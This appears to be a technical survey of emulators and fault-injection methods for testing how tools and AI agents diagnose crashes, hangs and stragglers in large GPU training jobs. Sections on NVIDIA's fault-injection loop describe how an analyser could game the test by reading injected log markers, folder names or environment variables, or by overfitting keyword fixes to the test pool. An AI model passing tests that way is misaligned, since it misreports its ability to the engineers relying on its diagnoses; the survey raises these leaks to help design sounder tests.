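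*Maya* (2025) similarly runs unmodified training code on an imitation GPU, but predicts computation times with statistical and analytical models. It then works out the timing of the whole job from the recorded trace.

### The real NCCL on servers without GPUs

Phantora replaces NCCL, so an agent can't use it to find bugs in NCCL. Meta's engineers instead ran unmodified NCCL on CPU servers and emulated CUDA and the network hardware that copies data directly between machines' memories. They started about 96,000 ranks on 3,072 servers, roughly 32 per server.

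The emulation exposed a fault that nobody had planted. Above about 64,000 ranks, so many processes tried to connect at once that the queue for incoming connections overflowed, and the system silently dropped some connections. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* lists other start-up problems at this scale. In ordinary NCCL, each rank has to contact rank 0 in turn, so the last of 100,000 ranks waits 100 seconds to connect.

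This is the best example of an emulator revealing something new, and it did so because it ran the real code with the real number of connections. A thousand-rank version would not have shown the problem. It is also the most expensive of the emulators, although 3,072 CPU servers are much easier to get than 96,000 GPUs.

Faults in drivers and switches occur even lower in the stack. *Cnuas* (Janjua, O'Connell and Penica, 2026) emulates the network adapters, switches and power-management firmware of two racks on an ordinary x86 machine. The software being tested reaches the emulated devices through a Linux driver, so an agent could inspect a switch's forwarding table or read a power supply's telemetry. The emulator is designed to reproduce the devices' behavior but not their speed, and its emulated GPU is still an early prototype. For now, it could support a small exercise in diagnosing a misconfigured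 network, but not a training job with a thousand ranks.

### RankLens: one real rank and a recording

RankLens, the subject of the October 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, runs a single rank on one GPU with real arithmetic. It needs the original training script and, for most purposes, a recording from a real run at the target scale. RankLens intercepts each collective and supplies what the missing ranks would have contributed, at one of three levels of detail:

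- Structure mode reproduces which collectives the rank issues, and in what order.
- Structure-plus-timing mode also makes each collective finish after its recorded duration, or after an estimate when no recording fits. Meanwhile the rank can go on with other computation, as it would on a cluster.
- Value-enhanced mode also copies the recorded result into the rank's memory, so the computation continues with the numbers it would really have received.

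On jobs of 8 to 64 GPUs, the error in step time was below 5%, and below 4.5% when all durations came from recordings. Nobody has published results for larger jobs. Recording adds less than 4% to training time unless it includes message contents.

Wang and colleagues also tested a numerical fault. They trained a 577-parameter model on two GPUs and set one element of rank 1's gradient to NaN. The all-reduce carried it to rank 0, where one parameter became NaN after the update. They then replayed rank 0 alone on one GPU three times. Each time, NaN appeared in the same places as in the real run, and every other number matched exactly. They could also use a debugger to stop the program between the all-reduce and the update and inspect the bad gradient.

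An agent given this replay could work out that the NaN arrived through the all-reduce, but not that rank 1 had sent it, because the recording contains only the sum that rank 0 received. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate whether a remote cause could be located automatically. To make this a complete diagnostic task, the tester would also have to record what each rank put into the all-reduce.

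RankLens somewhat overestimates the benefit of repairs. In another experiment, the researchers moved a wait to a later point in the program so that computation and communication could overlap. The replay predicted a 23.6% shorter step, but on two real GPUs the step became only 14.75% shorter. Overlapping with communication slowed the real computation more than it did in the replay, probably because the two compete for the same hardware. An agent that tested this repair in RankLens would correctly conclude that it helps but overestimate how much.

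RankLens completes every collective itself, so a missing partner can't cause a hang. A straggler elsewhere in the job appears only as a long wait, and only if it was already slow during the recording.

### PrismLLM: a few real ranks among replayed ones

Real ranks can also exchange real messages with emulated ones. *Towards a Flexible and High-Fidelity Approach to Distributed DNN Training Emulation* (Liu, Ojewale and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuronaBox, an early prototype that connected one real node to one emulated node and matched the real training time to within 1%. PrismLLM (Jia and colleagues at Alibaba, May 2026) extends the idea to thousands of ranks.

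PrismLLM divides its machines into two groups. Sandbox nodes run the unmodified training program for the ranks that an engineer wants to observe. Assistant nodes host "virtual" ranks, which replace all the others. For many jobs, one eight-GPU node of each kind is enough. The virtual ranks follow a predetermined sequence of operations, so PrismLLM must first determine what every rank does, in what order and for how long, without running the whole job.

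#### Recording and timing

PrismLLM first runs the job's ranks a few at a time, swapping them on and off the GPUs, which is called context switching. Suppose eight ranks have to join an all-reduce but there are only four GPUs. The first four ranks run until they reach the all-reduce, where they have to wait for the others. PrismLLM saves their inputs and GPU state in the host's memory, then loads the other four. Once all eight inputs are available, the CPU adds them, and each rank later continues with the true result. At the end, PrismLLM has a graph of every rank's computations and communications and the dependencies between them.

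Context switching is slow because saving and restoring a nearly full 80 GB GPU can take more than two minutes. Recording a 2,048-GPU job on 32 GPUs took about nine hours. Engineers can shorten the recording to 64 minutes by supplying plausible results for the collectives in advance, so no rank waits for another. Since data-parallel copies of the model perform the same operations, engineers can also record one copy of 32 ranks and reuse the recording for the other 63 copies, which cuts the time to about a minute.

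Both shortcuts are reasonable for predicting the speed of a healthy job, but they remove too much for a test of diagnosis. In Meta's timeout example, one rank took a different code path from all the others. PrismLLM would miss this if that rank was in one of the 63 copies it didn't record, or if the supplied values returned it to the normal path.

Swapping makes the timings in the recorded graph useless, so PrismLLM runs the job again in slices. In a 1,024-rank job, ranks 0 to 7 run on the sandbox node while virtual ranks respond to their messages, then ranks 8 to 15 run the same way, and so on. As before, one data-parallel copy can represent the rest. Each slice gives realistic durations for its own ranks because they have the GPUs to themselves.

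The slices started at different times, so PrismLLM has to align their timings. When a rank in one slice receives a tensor from a rank in another, the receive can't finish before the send has started. If the timings break this rule, PrismLLM moves the receive to a possible time and adjusts the timing of everything that depends on it. On a 235-billion-parameter model, the emulated iteration took 5.13 seconds without this step and 5.7 seconds with it, so skipping it would have caused an error of about 10%.

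#### Running the job

In the final emulation, the sandbox ranks train as usual. A virtual rank skips its computation, waits for the recorded duration and then sends real data through NCCL. PrismLLM doesn't need to start every virtual rank, because in a ring all-reduce a rank exchanges data only with its neighbours. For a job with 2,000 virtual ranks, this and related pruning reduced the process groups PrismLLM had to create from 8,617 to 82.

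The neighbours then have to make up for the ranks that don't exist. Say ranks 43 and 44 are real, and rank 44 should end up with the full sum *F* of one chunk of data. The chunk arrives by way of rank 43, and each of the two adds its own value, *x*₄₃ and *x*₄₄. Virtual rank 42 therefore sends

F − x₄₃ − x₄₄

and the chunk comes to *F* when it reaches rank 44. For most tensors, including gradients, PrismLLM uses placeholder values of a sensible size, because they don't affect which operations the program runs. Jia and colleagues accordingly advise against using it to study numerical drift or whether a model converges.

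PrismLLM was tested against real jobs on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, with models of 235 billion to about a trillion parameters. The emulator ran on two to six nodes. Its error in iteration time averaged 0.58% and never exceeded 1.98%. Its error in peak memory was under 0.01%, and jobs that ran out of memory on the cluster also did so in the emulator. SimAI's average error on the same kind of models was 77.2%.

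PrismLLM also emulated 8,192 GPUs with one sandbox node and one assistant node, or 16 GPUs in all. This tested time and memory, but the team couldn't compare the predicted iteration time with that of a real 8,192-GPU job because their cluster had only 2,048 GPUs. Two nodes can also be too few to emulate communication accurately. When one assistant node hosted all the virtual ranks for a 128-rank all-reduce of 32 GB, the operation took 267 ms instead of 178 ms. Adding assistant nodes relieves the bottleneck.

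### A straggler that the engineers had already measured

PrismLLM takes its timings from a few GPUs that are usually healthy, so the recorded graph contains no stragglers. An engineer can add them by giving a range of times for certain operations. PrismLLM picks durations from this range as it aligns the slices, and the delays spread through the graph to the ranks that have to wait.

To test this, Jia and colleagues ran jobs on 1,024 and 2,048 real GPUs and included nodes they knew were degraded. They measured every operation on every rank for ten iterations, gave the measurements to PrismLLM and compared its iteration times with the real ones. The average error was 0.65%, only slightly higher than for healthy jobs.

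None of the simulators in the previous section passed a comparable test with degraded hardware. But PrismLLM only reproduced a known fault. The engineers already had the full cluster and had measured how slow the slow nodes were. A tester who wanted the same accuracy would first need those full-scale measurements, from their own cluster or somebody else's. PrismLLM also accepts made-up durations, which require no measurements, but the 0.65% figure is little evidence of whether they are realistic.

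The measurements may also have included part of the answer. They covered all operations, presumably including collectives, and the time a healthy rank spends in a collective includes its wait for the slow rank. If PrismLLM received those waits as input, the test was easier than it appears.

Iteration time is also the wrong thing to check for diagnosis, because all the ranks share it and it can be right even if the emulator makes the wrong ranks wait. Jia and colleagues don't say whether a rank that draws a slow duration for one operation stays slow for the next, as a degraded node would. If PrismLLM makes a fresh draw each time, the slowness will move from rank to rank, and an agent will have no faulty node to find.

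#### A fault the engineers did not know about

PrismLLM helped engineers at Alibaba find the overheated node that was slowing a production job. The engineers knew only that the job was about 14% too slow. They paired the cluster's machines, one as the sandbox and the other as the assistant, ran the real training code for about 20 minutes, and then swapped the roles. One sandbox node had an iteration time of 6.40 seconds, compared with a median of 5.70 for the other pairs. They inspected it and found the low clock speed. Jia and colleagues say that general benchmark suites miss this kind of fault because it appears only under the sustained load of the particular job.

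The replay supplied the normal behaviour of the other ranks, and the fault came from the real hardware in the sandbox. A tester could do the same by capping the clock speed of one sandbox GPU. The emulated thousand-GPU job would slow down, and the agent could read a real clock speed from the capped GPU.

A fault on the sandbox node would be too easy for the agent to locate. In a 1,024-rank job with one sandbox node, only eight ranks run real computation on a GPU. The other 1,016 are virtual and have no temperatures, clock speeds or Python call stacks of their own. An agent could narrow the search to one node, before diagnosing anything, by looking for the ranks with complete telemetry. To prevent this, the tester would have to write believable telemetry for all the virtual ranks, as with a simulator.

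PrismLLM could probably simulate a hang, but not all the evidence an agent would normally have for diagnosing it. Because PrismLLM uses the real NCCL, a tester could edit the graph so that a virtual neighbour of the sandbox ranks never issues its all-reduce. The sandbox ranks would then wait for it and should eventually report a real watchdog timeout, though Jia and colleagues haven't tried this. The Flight Recorder method compares records from all the ranks in a process group, and PrismLLM never starts most of them. A tester could generate the missing records from the graph, which lists the collectives that each missing rank should have issued. Those records would not show why a virtual rank had stopped, because the graph contains only GPU events. A stall in data loading, for instance, appears as an unexplained gap.

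PrismLLM also leaves out congestion caused by cluster-wide traffic, because most of that traffic is never sent. Phantora does calculate how all the ranks' transfers compete for the links, though its timing is less accurate in Jia and colleagues' comparison.

The table compares the main emulators but omits Meta's GPU-free NCCL because it covers only the communication library. "Yes" means the developers designed the tool for that kind of fault or demonstrated it. "Perhaps" means the design seems to allow it but the developers report no test.

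| Fault | Fake process group | LocalTensor | Phantora | RankLens | PrismLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong layout or sharding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Out of memory | Partly, without NCCL's buffers | No | Yes | Perhaps, for one rank | Yes |
| Rank that misses a collective | No | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps, if it is a neighbour of a sandbox rank |
| Slow GPU | No | No | Only if the tester modifies Phantora | Only as recorded waiting time | Yes, from supplied timings or in the sandbox |
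| Slow link | No | No | Perhaps | Only as recorded waiting time | Perhaps |
| Congestion across the cluster | No | No | Yes, in simplified form | Only as recorded waiting time | No |
| NaN in a gradient | No | Perhaps, in small programs | No | Yes, on the rank that receives it | Perhaps, for a few steps |
| Overheated GPU with real sensor readings | No | No | No | Perhaps, on its one GPU | Yes, in the sandbox |

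## Injecting crashes, hangs and slow workers into small jobs

An emulator actually runs only part of a job, and the tester may have to invent telemetry for the rest. A job on two to eight nodes produces real telemetry from every rank, including the one the tester deliberately breaks. Engineers first developed this kind of fault injection for computer systems in general, and its best-known form comes from Netflix.

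### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen servers while customers are using them. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) compares this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every week to make sure you can still change it. Chaos Monkey ran during the working day, with engineers standing by. A companion program, Latency Monkey, delayed messages between services. A Netflix article in ACM Queue explains that a server that works badly is harder to detect than a dead one.

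Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned these habits into an experimental method. One of their examples is the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching:

1. Choose a measure of the system's normal behaviour. Netflix uses the number of videos that viewers start each second.
2. Predict that the measure will stay normal despite the fault. If the bookmark is missing, the player can simply start the video from the beginning.
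3. Cause the fault for a small percentage of users and leave a control group alone.
4. Compare the two groups. A difference means the engineers have found a weakness.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short public statement of the method, recommends experimenting on production traffic but limiting the "blast radius", the part of the system an injected fault can harm.

### What changes for a synchronous job

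Netflix can shut down a server because others take over its work, but an ordinary training job has no spare ranks. One dead rank therefore affects the whole job, leaving no unaffected ranks to serve as a control group. Limiting the damage within a job requires a different training method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the cluster into "learners" that train separately and combine their updates without waiting for any that are missing. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, each interrupted about once a year, goodput was 40% with one learner and 86% with 16.

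To study ordinary training, a tester can limit the damage by injecting the fault into a separate small job. The control is another run of the same job without the fault, and its iteration time and loss define normal behaviour. Unlike Netflix, which hopes that users won't notice the fault, the tester needs it to do visible harm so that the agent has something to explain.

Small jobs can make some kinds of diagnosis harder. Wang's SCOUT, a system for locating faulty ranks, compares each rank with the ranks doing the same work in other data-parallel copies of the model, and flags as suspect the one that disagrees with the majority. The Llama 3 405B run had 128 copies. A job with eight ranks and 4-way tensor parallelism has only two, so there is no majority if they disagree.

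### What to break, and what the agent would see

| Layer | Injection | Usual symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Kill a rank | The rank disappears, and the launcher stops the job or the other ranks time out |
| Process | Freeze a rank | A hang, with no further output from that rank |
| Python | Raise an exception | An error message and a crash, unless the code catches the exception |
| Python | Hold the global interpreter lock | A hang, because that rank's training code can't continue |
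| GPU | Stall the GPU | A hang |
| GPU | Cause a GPU error | An error on one rank, then a crash |
| GPU | Lower the clock speed | A straggler |
| Network | Drop or delay packets | Slow collectives, or a timeout if the fault is severe |
| Monitoring | Report a false hardware error | An alarm, while training continues normally |

The simplest way to inject a failure is to kill a process. *FailBench* (2026), which compares the fault tolerance of different training architectures, sends the Linux signal SIGKILL to a chosen rank on a fixed schedule, so every architecture can face the same failures. SIGKILL ends a process immediately, before it can log anything. The benchmark runs on nodes with four V100 GPUs, a much older model than the H100.

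Python's global interpreter lock allows only one thread of a process to run Python code at a time. If the injected code never releases it, the rank's training code can't issue the next collective, and the other ranks wait. A stalled GPU can leave very similar evidence. According to PyTorch's post on Flight Recorder, a rank may be missing from a collective or lag behind the others in it with either fault. The post adds that engineers also need the CPU threads' call stacks to tell such causes apart. A test that provides only Flight Recorder files should therefore accept "rank 5 hung" as a full answer.

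*Enhancing Cluster Resilience* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested its diagnostic agent on a straggler created by lowering one GPU's clock speed. The agent found and fixed the problem within minutes, while a senior engineer using existing detection software would have needed nearly an hour, according to the paper. This was only one fault, and it may have been an easy one, depending on what the agent could read. A GPU that slows down from overheating is hot, but one slowed by a tester has an unusual clock limit in its settings, which the agent could look up instead of investigating the slowdown.

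Network faults can be hard to inject. The Linux tool NetEm can drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt real traffic, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes in its review of injection methods, but it only affects packets that pass through the Linux kernel. On fast training networks, such as the InfiniBand network that FailBench uses, the adapters usually bypass the kernel and copy data directly between machines' memories. NetEm might then disturb the connections that start the job but not the gradient sums. The tester could instead make NCCL use ordinary network sockets, which would make communication much slower, or create the fault in an adapter or switch.

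#### False alarms from healthy hardware

Faking a hardware error is easier than causing one. NVIDIA's *Error Injection* guide describes how to do this in DCGM, its GPU monitoring software. One command sets a GPU's count of PCIe replays (repeated transmissions on its link to the server) to 99,999, and DCGM's health report then recommends reconnecting the card, even though nothing is wrong with it. NVIDIA turns the feature off by default and restricts it to isolated test machines, because every program that reads from the monitor will get the false value.

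Other tools write errors where engineers would look for them. nv-oviya (2025), a developer on NVIDIA's model-serving software Dynamo, added a program that writes XID errors (the GPU driver's numbered errors) to the kernel log in the driver's own format. Huawei Ascend's *Adaptation Example for PyTorch (MindSpeed-LLM)* has a setting that simulates a memory error on rank 1 at the third iteration and on rank 2 at the tenth. The training code raises an exception and a modified memory check confirms the error, but the memory is fine.

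These tools test whether monitoring and repair software responds correctly to an alarm. The documentation for NVIDIA's NVSentinel demonstrates the whole process on a machine without GPUs. The tools are less useful for creating the main fault in a test of diagnosis, because an agent that checked the "faulty" GPU itself would find it healthy and could reasonably reject the expected answer. They would be good for creating distractions, though. A tester could stall a GPU on one node and raise a false PCIe warning on another, which would resemble the Tencent case in which operators repaired a network port while the real fault was in computation.

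The tester should also check what each code means. NVIDIA's Dynamo documentation describes XID 79 as a memory page fault, but the driver uses that number for a GPU that has dropped off the PCIe bus. A tester who copied the description would mark a correct diagnosis as wrong.

### NVIDIA's fault-injection loop

The closest existing test of automated diagnosis is NVIDIA's *fault-injection-loop*. It is part of the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension, an open-source package that detects faults in PyTorch jobs and restarts the affected jobs. NVIDIA still labels the package experimental. The loop consists of scripts and written instructions that an AI coding agent can follow. According to *nvrx-attr*, NVIDIA's overview of the package's diagnostic tools, the loop has worked only with the training framework Megatron-LM so far. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published any results from it, and the small table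 of scores in the instructions is there only to show the format.

Each experiment specifies a fault, a rank, an iteration and the number of nodes. For example, GPU_SLEEP:1:5:2 stalls the GPU of rank 1 at iteration 5 of a two-node job. The default pool contains 34 experiments, all at iteration 5, on nodes with four GPUs each.

| Fault | Experiments | Nodes | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled GPU | 12 | 2, 4 and 8 | 0, 1, a middle rank and the last |
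| GPU error | 6 | 2, 4 and 8 | 0 and 1 |
| SIGKILL | 4 | 2, 4 and 8 | 0 and 1 |
| Invalid memory access on the CPU (segmentation fault) | 3 | 2 and 4 | 0 and 1 |
| Python's global lock held | 2 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Process frozen | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Aborts, exceptions and other signals | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The loop then works as follows:

1. The scripts submit two jobs at a time. The default job trains a version of Llama 4 Scout with fewer layers and may run for up to 30 minutes. The fault comes 15 seconds after the chosen iteration.
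2. When a job ends, two programs examine what it left behind. The log analyser, which uses the language model Nemotron 3 Super, reads the training log, explains the failure and decides whether to restart. The other program compares the Flight Recorder files from the different ranks, using a fixed algorithm.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.5-397B by default, acts as the judge. It receives the correct answer, the output of both programs and the last 400 lines of the log.
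4. The coding agent or an engineer looks for patterns in the mistakes, changes the log analyser and runs the failed experiments again.

The judge scores the restart decision, the fault description and the fault location separately. It records whether the log analyser names the faulty rank as the main cause or only mentions it, and whether the Flight Recorder analysis narrows the fault down to the exact rank, one node or a block of ranks.

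Partial credit for the right node makes sense because operators usually replace whole nodes, as Wan and colleagues did. But credit for the right block of ranks is meaningless at this scale. A block has 32 ranks by default and the largest job in the pool also has 32, so the program earns the credit by placing the fault anywhere in the job.

For GPU errors, the restart score only measures whether the analyser follows NVIDIA's policy. The expected decision depends on the type of fault, and NVIDIA treats a simple restart after a GPU error as a mistake. But software caused the error on a working GPU, so a restart on the same node would probably succeed, and the experiment can't show whether the policy was right.

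#### How far guessing would get

The choice of ranks is a bigger problem. Rank 1 is at fault in 19 of the 34 experiments and rank 0 in another 9. An analyser that always blamed rank 1 would be right 56% of the time without reading anything. One that mentioned both ranks in every answer would get credit for the right rank in 82% of cases. Since both ranks are on the first node, always blaming that node would also be right 82% of the time. The tester could fix this by choosing the ranks at random.

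In more than half of the experiments a rank crashes, which usually makes it easy to locate. The other 15 are hangs. The pool has no stragglers, network faults or healthy runs, so an analyser would lose no points for raising false alarms. The expected explanations are also shallow. "Rank 1 received SIGKILL" counts as a complete answer in the loop, but an engineer on a real cluster would want to know who or what sent the signal. Often the operating system sends it because the server has run out of memory.

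### How the answer leaks into the evidence

The training code writes a marker to the log when it injects a fault, so that NVIDIA's scripts can check whether the job reached that point. An analyser can give a perfect diagnosis just by reading the marker. NVIDIA removes the markers from the judge's copy of the log, but the instructions include no such step for the analyser, and their example command gives it the original file. Unless the analyser filters out the markers itself, its score could be much too high.

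Like a marker, file paths, environment variables and error messages could give the answer away. The loop stores each experiment in a folder named after its settings, such as n2_GPU_SLEEP_r1_i5 for the example above. The paths to the log and the Flight Recorder files both include that name, and some jobs print the Flight Recorder path in the log. The scripts put the fault and the rank in environment variables, which an agent with access to the running job could read. If the injected fault is an exception, the error message may well name the file that raised it, debug_fault_injection.py.

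*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which injects faults into systems built from AI agents, takes the safer approach of removing the markers and labels before diagnosis and storing each fault's type and location separately. For a training job, the tester should also give the folders meaningless names and, where possible, cause the fault from outside the training code.

A tester can check for leaks by planting a false marker in the log. If the marker is for rank 3 but the stalled GPU belongs to rank 5, an agent that blames rank 3 is reading the marker.

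### When the evidence is missing

A hang produces Flight Recorder files only if the job keeps running until the watchdog times out, which takes ten minutes by default. A 30-minute job that took more than 20 minutes to start would end too soon. Other safety software can also stop the job before the watchdog times out. In an example from NVIDIA's *Resiliency* guide, the launcher allows 180 seconds for each training step, so with the default watchdog setting it would stop a hung job before any files were written. NVIDIA's loop records such cases as "no_dumps" and suggests changing a timeout.

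Sometimes the analyser misses files that exist. NVIDIA's package looked for Flight Recorder files only in /mnt/checkpoints, so when jobs kept their logs in /mnt/logs and their Flight Recorder files in /mnt/logs/checkpoints, it based its report on the log alone. *fix(attribution): discover FR dumps beside app logs* (namitdhameja, 2026) addresses this problem. On a test job, the corrected version found the files and identified rank 0 as the one that had hung. A reviewer objected that the fix still relied on a guess about the files' location, and proposed that the launcher pass on the location.

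Freezing a whole process may also give the agent a clue that a real failure would not. The thread that writes the process's Flight Recorder file freezes too, so the agent can find the faulty rank by checking which file is missing. In real timeouts at Meta, nearly every job produces a complete set of files.

Hangs on rank 0 are especially hard to diagnose. NVIDIA warns in its instructions that such a hang silences the watchdog on the other ranks, so the log contains little that points to rank 0. It suggests that the analyser flag rank 0 as the likely source whenever the other ranks are silent. That rule would help on this pool, but the other ranks are also silent when a job ends before the watchdog's time limit, whichever rank is at fault. If the expected evidence is missing, the tester should mark the run as invalid and leave it out of the analyser's score.

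### Errors by the judge, and fixes that fit the test

A script could do most of the scoring in NVIDIA's loop without a language model. It could check whether the analyser named the right rank and made the expected restart decision, if the analyser gave both in fixed fields. Only the description of the fault requires judgement. A language-model judge that has been given the answer may score a vague description too highly, and it gets only 400 lines of the log. With 32 ranks, that is about 12 lines per rank. A single timeout message with its stack trace can take up most of those, and the line that explains the failure may come earlier. NVIDIA's rules could also cause confusion, because they say the score for the Flight Recorder analysis should be "rank", "node", "segment", "false" or "no_dumps", but the sample table has "true" in that column. An engineer should score a sample of the answers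 without seeing the judge's verdicts, to find out how often the two disagree.

The loop could also fit the analyser too closely to its own tests. After each change to the analyser, the loop reruns the failed experiments, and it stops when every experiment has passed in two consecutive rounds of changes. Later rounds vary the iteration and try some faults on more nodes, but they use the same 12 types of fault. One of NVIDIA's suggested fixes is to add keywords for SIGKILL and segmentation faults. An analyser with enough such fixes could pass all 34 experiments and still fail on a real crash that is logged in different words.

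Using every experiment to improve the analyser is a reasonable way to find bugs and make sure they don't come back, but those experiments can't then measure how accurate it will be on new failures. To measure that, the developers would have to set aside some faults, ranks and models from the beginning and score the finished analyser on them once. A stall in data loading would be a good choice, since it's a common kind of cause at Meta and isn't in the pool.

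## What research on fault-tolerant training and diagnosis tools has injected

NVIDIA has published no scores from its loop, but other engineers have broken training jobs on purpose and reported the results. Some build systems that keep training after a node fails, and measure how much time the job loses. Others build tools that find a faulty rank or server, and measure how often or how fast the tools find it. Neither group was testing AI agents, but the diagnosis tools' scores can serve as a baseline for them.

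### Systems that survive a failure

The simplest experiment kills workers on a schedule. *FailBench* does this on eight GPUs with three schedules: a single crash, several crashes at once, and a cascade. It combines seven ways of organizing training with eight recovery methods. With ring all-reduce, saving checkpoints to disk slowed healthy training by 0.5%. In the same setup, restoring a copy kept in another worker's memory took about 17 milliseconds, but this speed made little difference when re-forming the process groups took seconds.

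Throughput can be a misleading measure of how well training survives a fault. In gossip training, each worker averages its model with its neighbours' models instead of joining an all-reduce. *FailBench* found that gossip training processed 17.9% more samples per second after a worker died, but the model didn't learn any faster. The timing of its faults also helps just-in-time checkpointing, which saves the model only when a warning arrives. On larger models, *FailBench* delays the crash until there has been time to save, whereas real GPUs can fail without warning.

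Replaying a record of real node losses gives more natural timing. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, and can take them back (preempt them) at any time. *Bamboo* (2022), which describes a system for training on such machines, includes full-day records of preemptions on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Losses can come close together, and the cloud adds replacements a few at a time while it is still removing other machines. Killing nodes at a constant random rate would miss much of this clustering. In a trial on 64 spot instances, a GPT-2 job that relied on checkpoints rolled back so often that training slowed significantly. A tester can remove and return nodes at the recorded times, so that every system faces the same losses and replacements.

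According to *FailBench*, Bamboo and the 2023 system Oobleck both keep backups of pipeline stages so that another worker can take over from a lost one. The benchmark estimates the overhead of this redundancy without running either system. It copies each worker's state to another worker at every step, which the paper warns makes recovery look slower than it would be.

PyTorch's torchft framework divides a job into replica groups, each with a complete copy of the model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Large-Scale Training*, tried it at AMD with an 8-billion-parameter model. When one of two groups failed, the other detected the broken connection and continued alone. The failed group later copied the current weights from the surviving group, which took 0.56 seconds, and rejoined. That figure excludes repairing or replacing a node and restarting its processes. Hou and colleagues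 give no failure rate and don't explain how they caused the failure. They describe the work as "hundred-GPU scale", although the test system they list has 32 GPUs.

Meta has used a similar design on about 98,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report that a failure stalled training for 3 minutes, compared with 10 minutes when the whole job had to restart. They calculate that this would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%, assuming a failure every 18 minutes. They couldn't repeat their measurements of ordinary restarts to average out the noise because large runs are so expensive. They used only 256 GPUs to test the effect on the model's quality.

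Identifying the failed node is easy in most of these experiments. The cloud company knows which machine it took back, and torchft's surviving workers detect a closed connection. An agent test could therefore reuse the experiments' failure schedules, but it would need harder problems to diagnose. Slow GPUs and links are harder to locate. *FailBench* omits them, but developers of diagnosis tools often inject them.

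### Meta's 1,500 hangs

Meta ran the largest of the diagnosis trials. Over several days, Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs. The failures made the jobs hang, and Meta's diagnosis tool had to find the server responsible. It named the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 33 or so, it gave a short list of candidates that included the right server.

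The tool traces which collectives are waiting for others. For example, a gradient sum may be waiting for ranks that are still in a tensor-parallel collective. The tool follows this chain until it reaches a collective that isn't waiting for another one. It then traces the waits among the ranks in that collective, separating those that never joined from those that joined but made no progress. The ranks at the end of the chain are the suspects. The analysis takes under five seconds, even for a 32,000-GPU job.

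If the 1,500 cases were independent, chance alone would move the score by less than a percentage point either way, but choosing different faults could move it much further. Salpekar and colleagues don't break down the failures by type, and they report no comparable trial of the tool's method for slow jobs. The trial was also much smaller than the jobs Meta runs. In a 400-GPU job, the tool has about 50 servers to choose from, compared with about 4,000 in a 32,000-GPU job.

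### Smaller trials with more kinds of fault

*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance tool that tracks progress inside a collective. The tool counts how many chunks of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent, and how many transfers have finished. If the GPU has prepared more chunks than the card has sent, the problem is probably in the network. If the three counts are equal but the collective isn't finished, the GPU has stopped preparing data.

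Deng and colleagues tested Mycroft on four machines with 32 A100 GPUs in total, injecting seven faults. They shut down a network card, limited a card's bandwidth, slowed a PCIe link, lowered a GPU's power limit, ran extra computation, added network traffic, and made an NCCL thread sleep for a second at random moments. Mycroft found the source each time within 13 seconds. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, which records when each GPU operation starts and ends, couldn't identify the faulty machine in the two cases they compared.

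Gu and colleagues tested CCL-D, Ant Group's tool, on 16 GPUs. They froze processes, made ranks call mismatched collectives, caused GPU and network-card failures, throttled GPUs, triggered Python's garbage collector (which pauses a program to free memory) and disturbed network links. They sorted the resulting hangs and slowdowns into six types. CCL-D handled all six, and none of the five methods they compared it with handled more than three.

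The comparison is rather coarse, because each method gets only a tick or a cross for each type of fault. Greyhound, a tool for finding slowdowns, gets a cross for slow computation because it misses garbage collection, even though it can detect a throttled GPU. Gu and colleagues also assume that three of the other methods need at least 30 minutes to notice a hang, which they give as the default limit of PyTorch's watchdog, while CCL-D needs five. PyTorch's engineers describe a ten-minute default, which would make CCL-D twice as fast rather than six times as fast.

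SCOUT, which compares ranks that do the same work, passed all 150 of its tests on hangs and stalled data loading. It also identified a straggler in three out of three trials on 16 GPUs. Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate well, since a tool that was right 37% of the time would pass all three about once in twenty attempts. The trials were also very similar, as each delayed rank 9 by 250 milliseconds. Wang limits the results to the injected faults and doesn't present them as a success rate for physical failures.

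*FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool used at Ant Group. When a collective hangs, FLARE attaches a debugger to the stuck GPU programs and reads how many steps of the ring each has completed. The connection with the fewest steps points to the fault. The team tested this by suspending one of 16 GPUs in a communication-only script, and FLARE found it in 29 to 309 seconds. They also planted two software slowdowns in a 256-GPU job, one from garbage collection and one from a needless instruction to wait for the GPU. Both clearly changed the pattern of delays that FLARE monitors.

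### The same tools in production

| Tool | Injected faults | Result on them | Result in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tool | About 1,500 hangs, hundreds of GPUs per job | Right server in 97.8% of cases | In continuous use, no accuracy given |
| Mycroft | 7 faults on 32 GPUs | All located within 13 seconds | One network flow singled out in 705 of 1,253 analyses, accuracy unknown |
| CCL-D | 6 types of hang and slowdown on 16 GPUs | All 6 types handled | 28 cases in a month, against 8 found by hand in an earlier month |
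| SCOUT | Hangs and stragglers on 16 GPUs | 150 of 150 hang and input tests, 3 of 3 slow GPUs | No production trial |
| FLARE | 1 suspended GPU out of 16 | Found in 29 to 309 seconds | 9 real slowdowns and 2 false alarms among 113 jobs |

None of these tools has a published accuracy for the same kind of fault both injected and in production, so nobody can tell how well accuracy on injected faults predicts accuracy in production. Deng and colleagues explain that the causes of production failures are difficult to label. They know that Mycroft narrowed the problem to one network flow in 56% of analyses, but not how often that flow was the right one. Mycroft stayed fairly fast in production, where it noticed 90% of stuck jobs within 15 seconds and then took under 20 seconds to analyse about 60% of cases.

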